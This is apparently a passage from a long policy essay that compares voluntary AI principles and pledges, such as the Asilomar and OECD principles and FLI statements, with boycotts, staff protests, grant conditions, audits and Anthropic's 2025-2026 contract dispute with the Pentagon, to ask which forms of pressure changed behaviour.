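In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles that 42 governments backed from the start. Like the Asilomar principles, they are not binding, but they have had more official use. The G20 based its AI principles on them a month later, and the European Union drew on the OECD's definition of an AI system for its AI Act of 2024. If the Asilomar principles had shaped the OECD's text, they would have reached many governments indirectly.

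| Subject | Asilomar principles (2017) | OECD principles (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Systems should be safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime | Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle |
| Transparency | People should be able to find out why a system caused harm | People should be able to understand and challenge results that affect them |
| Values | Systems should be compatible with dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity | AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values |
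| Responsibility | Designers and builders have a moral stake in how people use their systems | AI actors should be accountable, according to their roles |
| Autonomous weapons | States or others should avoid an arms race | No principle |
| Superintelligence | Only for the benefit of all humanity | No principle |

The Asilomar and OECD sentences on safety are strikingly alike, but this may not be because one influenced the other. Almost any list of AI principles would include one on safety, and engineers discussed the whole life of a system long before 2017. The two groups of drafters may also have read the same things. The Future of Life Institute began its list by looking for overlap among existing reports, so ideas in the Asilomar principles often have older sources. The OECD also had its own group of more than 50 experts.

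The OECD left out the arms race, superintelligence and systems that improve themselves, the subjects that most distinguish FLI's Asilomar list from others. It also repeatedly named "AI actors", meaning the organisations and people who develop or operate AI systems, as the ones who should act, whereas the Asilomar participants had mostly avoided saying who should. The two lists do overlap, but the overlap is weak evidence that Asilomar influenced the OECD.

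The Asilomar principles' route into European law is better documented. *AI4People* (2018), by Luciano Floridi and colleagues, compared six sets of AI principles, including Asilomar's, and condensed them into five. It called one of the five "explicability", an unusual word for making AI both understandable and accountable. Floridi also belonged to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which used the same word for one of its four ethical principles in 2019. The preamble of the EU's AI Act refers to that group's guidelines. The Asilomar principles were thus one of at least six sources for a document that influenced the Act's preamble, which is not binding. This shows some influence, but not enough to support FLI's description of its principles as among the most influential of their kind.

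### Can voluntary principles stand in for regulation?

Some critics think voluntary principles are worse than useless because they delay binding rules. A company under pressure can publish a list of principles and tell legislators the industry is already dealing with the problem. Legislators who are short of time or reluctant to annoy the company can then turn to something else. People often call this "ethics washing".

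In 2019, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, described the group's own guidelines as "ethics washing". He had helped to draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons. According to Metzinger, other members of the group, which included many people from industry, had the term "red lines" removed, and the final text described such uses only as critical concerns.

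A government could hardly cite the weapons letters or the pledge as a reason not to regulate, because the letters' signers asked for law and the pledge's signers gave the lack of laws as the reason for their promise. It could more easily cite the CCW's guiding principles of 2019. The American proposal to spend five years working on optional guidelines would have postponed a treaty in this way.

The Asilomar principles are more exposed to the objection, since most of them contain no call for legislation. Still, California's legislators kept proposing laws after endorsing them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of ACR 96 lists four AI bills from the same session, including one on automated decision tools and one to create a state office for AI. Some of these failed, but nobody seems to have cited the Asilomar principles against them. It is harder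 to know how many bills legislators would have proposed without any voluntary principles.

Defenders of voluntary principles reply that such texts help prepare for law by giving legislators a vocabulary and letting companies try out rules before they become compulsory. Belfield reported in 2020 that Margrethe Vestager, then a European commissioner, had strongly indicated that the EU's coming regulation would build on the expert group's work. The guidelines that Metzinger considered ethics washing were followed by a law that bans some uses of AI. However, the law excludes military systems, so it did not restore his red line on autonomous weapons.

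More recent evidence comes from the safety frameworks that describe how AI companies will manage dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The first version of Anthropic's framework defined capability levels, the protections each level required and the duties of a responsible officer. Legislators can turn procedures like these into legal requirements much more easily than a principle that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible".

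Anthropic's framework also shows why a voluntary rule is a poor permanent substitute for a law. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that competition was part of the reason, since an executive thought it made no sense to make commitments alone while rivals were "blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation. A competitor that has promised nothing can take advantage of a company that keeps its promise, and only a rule that covers both solves that problem.

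### The organisers turn to law

FLI now puts much less trust in voluntary standards. The signers of its first letter, in 2015, recommended research. The signers of the 2017 Asilomar principles still accepted that people could develop superintelligence under the right conditions. In a 2023 letter, FLI asked AI laboratories to pause for six months and governments to step in if the laboratories refused.

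FLI's statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which FLI defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that development would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Wozniak among the signers, all of whom had signed at least two of the earlier statements. (FLI's page is dated March 2026, but Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the launch on 22 October 2025.) Hardin does not mention Musk or Hassabis, who had signed all five earlier statements, and FLI is unlikely to have left out two such famous names if they had signed.

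The new statement is stricter than the Asilomar principles, but like the signers of the old letters, its signers ask for a rule and promise nothing about their own work. They do not say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would be enough. Even its supporters describe it differently. Russell said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

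The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has also changed its methods. In 2024 it published *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a handbook for negotiators with a chapter on the history of the talks and a survey of which states support negotiations. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office and the Red Cross. According to Hardin's page, it also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI safety laws in the United States. These are ordinary lobbying methods, and they are better suited to changing a law than another open letter or pledge.

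The Future of Life Institute (FLI) already wanted a ban on autonomous weapons in its 2015 letter, and its basic demand has hardly changed. But its leaders now admit more openly that private commitments are inadequate. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demand to lift its limits on military use, FLI published *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum*. Tegmark praised Anthropic but added that people's safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy", and he asked lawmakers to write the limits into law. He did not mention the pledge he had announced in Stockholm eight years earlier.

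## Why did some comparable pledges have more effect?

Some pledges and protests have had more effect than FLI's statements because their supporters could withhold something the other side needed, such as research partnerships, labour, grants or a product. The pressure worked best where the other side had little to lose by giving in. At Google it succeeded in 2018 and failed in 2026, when much more was at stake.

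### The boycott of KAIST

Toby Walsh, a key organiser of the July 2018 pledge, had led a boycott of KAIST, one of South Korea's top universities, three months earlier. KAIST had opened a Research Centre for the Convergence of National Defence and Artificial Intelligence with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The Future of Life Institute objected that Hanwha made cluster munitions and a sentry robot that it described as fully autonomous.

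In early April, 56 AI and robotics researchers from 30 countries announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to its research. They would end the boycott only if KAIST's president assured them that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control" (Crowder, 2018). They had already asked him for this assurance without success.

The president, Sung-Chul Shin, now answered quickly. He said that KAIST had no "intention to engage in development of lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots" and would not conduct "any research activities counter to human dignity", including work on "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control", the researchers' own phrase. According to Fortune (2018), Walsh still had "a few question marks" but thought KAIST's response was broadly appropriate. TechCentral.ie's *Killer robot boycott ends*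 (2018) reported that the boycott ended on 9 April. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) described it as only "threatened", and it was probably over before anyone had to cancel a visit.

The boycott was also a kind of pledge, because its signers said what they would not do. But they aimed it at one university and told its president how to end it. The signers of the July pledge didn't offer anyone anything in return for changing their behavior.

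KAIST also stood to lose more from the pledge than any signatory did. Each researcher gave up possible collaborations with one university among hundreds, while KAIST risked losing contact with 56 specialists at once. A research university needs such contacts to recruit and to take part in international projects. The same 56 researchers could not have put much pressure on an army.

It is less clear that the boycott changed what the centre did. KAIST denied that it was developing autonomous weapons, so Shin may have promised only what he already intended. The centre also stayed open and kept its military purpose. NDTV listed the centre's planned work as command and control systems, navigation for large unmanned undersea vehicles, aircraft training, and tracking and recognising objects. An autonomous weapon needs software that tracks and recognises objects, and Hanwha could have built the rest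 of the weapon itself. Shin's assurance gave the researchers no right to inspect the centre.

### Google's employees and Project Maven

Google's employees had more power over Google than outside professors had over KAIST, because the company needed their work. In spring 2018 more than 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to cancel Project Maven, the Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and to promise that Google would never build warfare technology. They made up roughly one in twenty of the about 85,000 employees at Google's parent company.

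About a dozen employees resigned, equal to 0.3% of the number who had signed the letter. Google could easily survive that loss, but it could not know how many more employees would leave or how many graduates would choose another employer. On 1 June the head of its cloud business told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Six days later, Pichai published the company's AI principles, which included the promise not to build weapons.

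This was a bigger result than any signature on FLI's lists has clearly produced, but it had limits. Google finished the work it had agreed to do. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, so the employees only changed who analysed the footage. Google dropped its promise on weapons in 2025, less than seven years after making it.

The employees who opposed classified military work in April 2026 used the same method and failed. There were far fewer of them, and they wanted Google to refuse all such work, not just one project. The contract Google gave up in 2018 was reportedly worth about $9 million, though its managers hoped for much more later. By 2026 military AI was a far larger business, and the government had just shown with Anthropic how it might treat a company that refused its terms.

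With only two letters, these explanations are hard to separate. But employees' influence clearly depends on what the employer would lose by listening to them, and the 4,000 signatures in 2018 did not give later employees a veto.

### Research grants and recombinant DNA

In the 1970s, a voluntary pause by biologists turned into rules backed by funding. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. The first kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria.

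At first the moratorium, like the 2018 pledge, depended on scientists' good faith. But a biologist could tell fairly easily whether a planned experiment was on the list, and the pause was meant to be temporary. Berg's group also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee and write guidelines. The NIH was the main public funder of American biomedical research and could enforce the rules.

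About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Researchers could do low-risk experiments in an ordinary laboratory, but riskier ones required sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. They wanted to postpone a few experiments altogether.

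NIH issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants, so a researcher who ignored them could lose the laboratory's funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the necessary approval, and NIH later withdrew some of his funding.

FLI held its 2017 conference at the same location but had no equivalent of NIH. FLI could have attached rules to the research grants it awarded from Musk's donation, but those rules would not have influenced Google, which paid for its own research. NIH had so much influence because most American university biologists could not easily replace its money.

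The grant conditions had the same gap, because they did not bind private companies that took no NIH money, although many biotechnology companies said they would follow the guidelines. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, closed the gap locally in 1977 with an ordinance that covered all recombinant DNA research in the city, including research by companies. NIH repeatedly relaxed its guidelines from 1978, as experience suggested that most experiments were safer than people had feared.

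The organisers of the 1975 meeting also kept its agenda narrow, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, on which agreement would have been much harder. The FLI statements about weapons dealt with the kind of question the biologists had avoided.

### Physicists who refused missile defence money

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge neither to seek nor to accept SDI funds. By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half of the professors in the twenty leading US physics departments.

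This promise was easier to check than the 2018 pledge, which left room for argument about what "support" meant. Physicists usually know who is paying for their research, so signers could tell whether they were keeping their word. Their colleagues could often tell too, because scientists normally name their funders in their papers.

The pledge did not stop SDI. Congress gave the programme more than $3 billion for 1987, well below Reagan's request but more than the year before. Most of the money went to companies and government laboratories, and SDI officials said they had plenty of university applicants. The programme lasted until 1993, when the Clinton administration reduced its aims and renamed it.

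The signers may have helped persuade Congress to approve less money for SDI than Reagan wanted, by showing that many leading physicists thought the plan would not work. Congress also had a large budget deficit and an arms control treaty to consider, so the signers' influence is hard to measure. Many of them would probably never have applied for SDI money even without the pledge.

NIH could stop funding any laboratory that depended on its grants. The physicists could withhold only their own work, and SDI could hire other people. The signers of the 2018 weapons pledge are in the same weak position as the physicists, because an army can build an autonomous weapon without most of the world's AI researchers.

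### Scoring companies on their White House commitments

An audit puts less pressure on a company than a boycott or a lost grant, but it can show what each company has done. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) audited companies against the 2023 White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Seven companies made the commitments first, eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

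The eight commitments covered subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Wang and colleagues used the wording of the commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no questions. For example, for a promise to support outside reports of security flaws, they asked separately whether the company had set up bounties, contests or prizes for finding flaws, and whether its existing bounty programme included AI systems.

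They then searched for evidence in material each company had published by 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks and news reports, so that every company controlled the information used to judge it. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. A company's score was the percentage of the 30 points it earned.

OpenAI came first with 25 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed only about five months before the cut-off, came last with four points (13.3%). The average was 53%.

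The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven of the 16 got no points. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits its results for individual companies. Scores were also low on third-party reporting, the commitment about bounties, where the average was 34.4% and eight companies got no points.

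Zero points for third-party reporting is much better evidence that a company had not done what it promised than a low score for protecting its weights. A company may protect its weights well but say little about how, because publishing the details could help a thief. It has no such reason to hide a bounty programme, which works only if outsiders know about it.

The specific questions were also more useful than the vague ones. Anyone can look up whether a bounty programme covers AI systems, but almost any measure could count towards "advance privacy". Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child protection organisations, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

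Even with written criteria, the two scorers initially agreed on only 75.6% of the answers. Two people who each awarded about half the points at random would agree on about 50%. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

The Asilomar principles would be much harder to score because they rarely specify who should act. The most important evidence about the 2018 pledge would be in contracts that outsiders cannot read.

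The scores also do not show that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report within about six months what they have done to meet each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the commitment made a difference.

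### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

Anthropic put its limits on military use into the terms under which the Pentagon used its Claude models. This bound the customer, and none of FLI's signers had promised to bind their customers. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the limits worked and how the dispute over them began.

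US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first these prohibitions caused no trouble, and with them in place the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The limits were "purely contractual". Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude and had no technical way to stop a prohibited use. It therefore depended on its customer's honesty, much as Google later did, but the customer had accepted a clear prohibition.

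In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI could do. The argument about weapons is narrower than the moral objection in the 2018 pledge, because it would no longer apply if the model became reliable enough.

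The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. This is a reasonable principle in a democracy, where voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. But it does not oblige a company to sell its product for every purpose the government chooses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

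On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

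Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The Pentagon formally designated the company in early March under two laws, the first time an American company had received such a designation.

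Because there were two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they have disagreed.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and one of the two designations. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), she reasoned that if the Pentagon was worried about Claude, it could stop using it. The government had gone much further, apparently to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public, which probably violated the company's right to free speech. The government had also given Anthropic no chance to respond before acting.

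Lin made a final ruling in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. By then the evidence showed that Anthropic could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. She also pointed to an email that a senior Pentagon official sent Anthropic the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal, which the Pentagon was unlikely to want with a company it suspected of sabotage.

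In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, giving weight to the country's active military conflict, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority took seriously the possibility that a heavily restricted model would shut down during an operation. The majority also rejected the claim, which Lin had accepted, that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its opinions.

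Huamani (2026) explained in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it for defence work. Lin's ruling still blocks the wider measures, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The appeal in the California case was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

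On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the other case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had overturned similar rulings in favour of the government in three major cases since 2018.

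Winning both cases could protect Anthropic from punishment for speaking out, but it would not restore the company's contract terms, because the courts cannot make the Pentagon accept its limits. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose a supplier that would allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic agreed.

Still, the contract put a limit on the Pentagon, which the pledge could not do. The Pentagon accepted a written ban on using Claude for autonomous weapons, and it had to ask Anthropic when it wanted the ban removed. Anthropic refused, and it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Its refusal is therefore much better evidence of its intentions than signing a pledge at no cost would be. But the refusal covered only Claude, and two months later Google agreed to supply its own models for classified work on looser terms.

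### Were these simply the easy cases?

These comparisons may overstate how well pressure works. People are more likely to organise a boycott, or attach conditions to a grant, when they expect the other side to give in. A pledge backed by such pressure might therefore succeed mainly because its demands were easy to accept.

In several cases, complying took little sacrifice or served the interests of those who complied, which may help explain why these pledges had more effect. KAIST agreed not to develop weapons that it said it was not developing. Google gave up a contract that was tiny compared with its revenue. The biologists had a strong reason to accept safety rules, because the rules let them restart their experiments and made it less likely that Congress would pass stricter ones. Many biotechnology companies that did not depend on NIH for money also followed its guidelines, which suggests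 that grants were not the only reason people complied.

Easy agreement cannot be the whole explanation, though. The Asilomar principles had broad support at FLI's 2017 conference, yet it is hard to name anything a signer did differently as a result. The biologists in 1975 also largely agreed, but they had specific rules and a funder that could punish people who broke them, as Cline did.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that contract terms can give a company leverage even when the two sides bitterly disagree. The Pentagon accepted the company's terms when they barely restricted it, and the conflict came later, when it wanted to use AI more widely. Companies that signed the 2018 pledge could have put a similar limit in their sales contracts. Some later customers might have refused it, but the companies would at least have had to decide openly whether to remove it.

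The sample is also small and biased towards famous cases, since nobody keeps a list of boycotts that universities ignored or petitions that managers threw away. The cases come from different decades and fields, so the two Google letters, which involved the same company, are the most useful pair. They suggest that pressure works only if it would harm the other side more than giving in would, and that both harms can change within a few years.

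| Lever | Case | Outcome | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Boycott of KAIST, 2018 | Public assurance within days | The centre continued other military work, and nobody outside could inspect it |
| Labour | Google staff letter, 2018 | Google let Project Maven lapse and promised not to build weapons | Other contractors took over, and Google dropped its promise in 2025 |
| Labour | Google staff letter, 2026 | Google signed the classified agreement anyway | Fewer signers, a broader demand and a more valuable customer |
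| Funding with conditions | Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976 | A voluntary pause became rules tied to NIH grants | The rules did not bind companies that took no NIH money |
| Refusing funding | SDI pledge, 1985 to 1986 | About 6,500 signatures, but the programme continued | Other researchers and companies took the money |
| Audit | White House commitments, scored to the end of 2024 | Public scores from 13.3% to 83.3% | The scores measured what companies published, and low scorers faced no penalty |
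| Contract | Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2025 to 2026 | The Pentagon accepted the limits at first, and Anthropic later refused to drop them | The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and turned to other suppliers |
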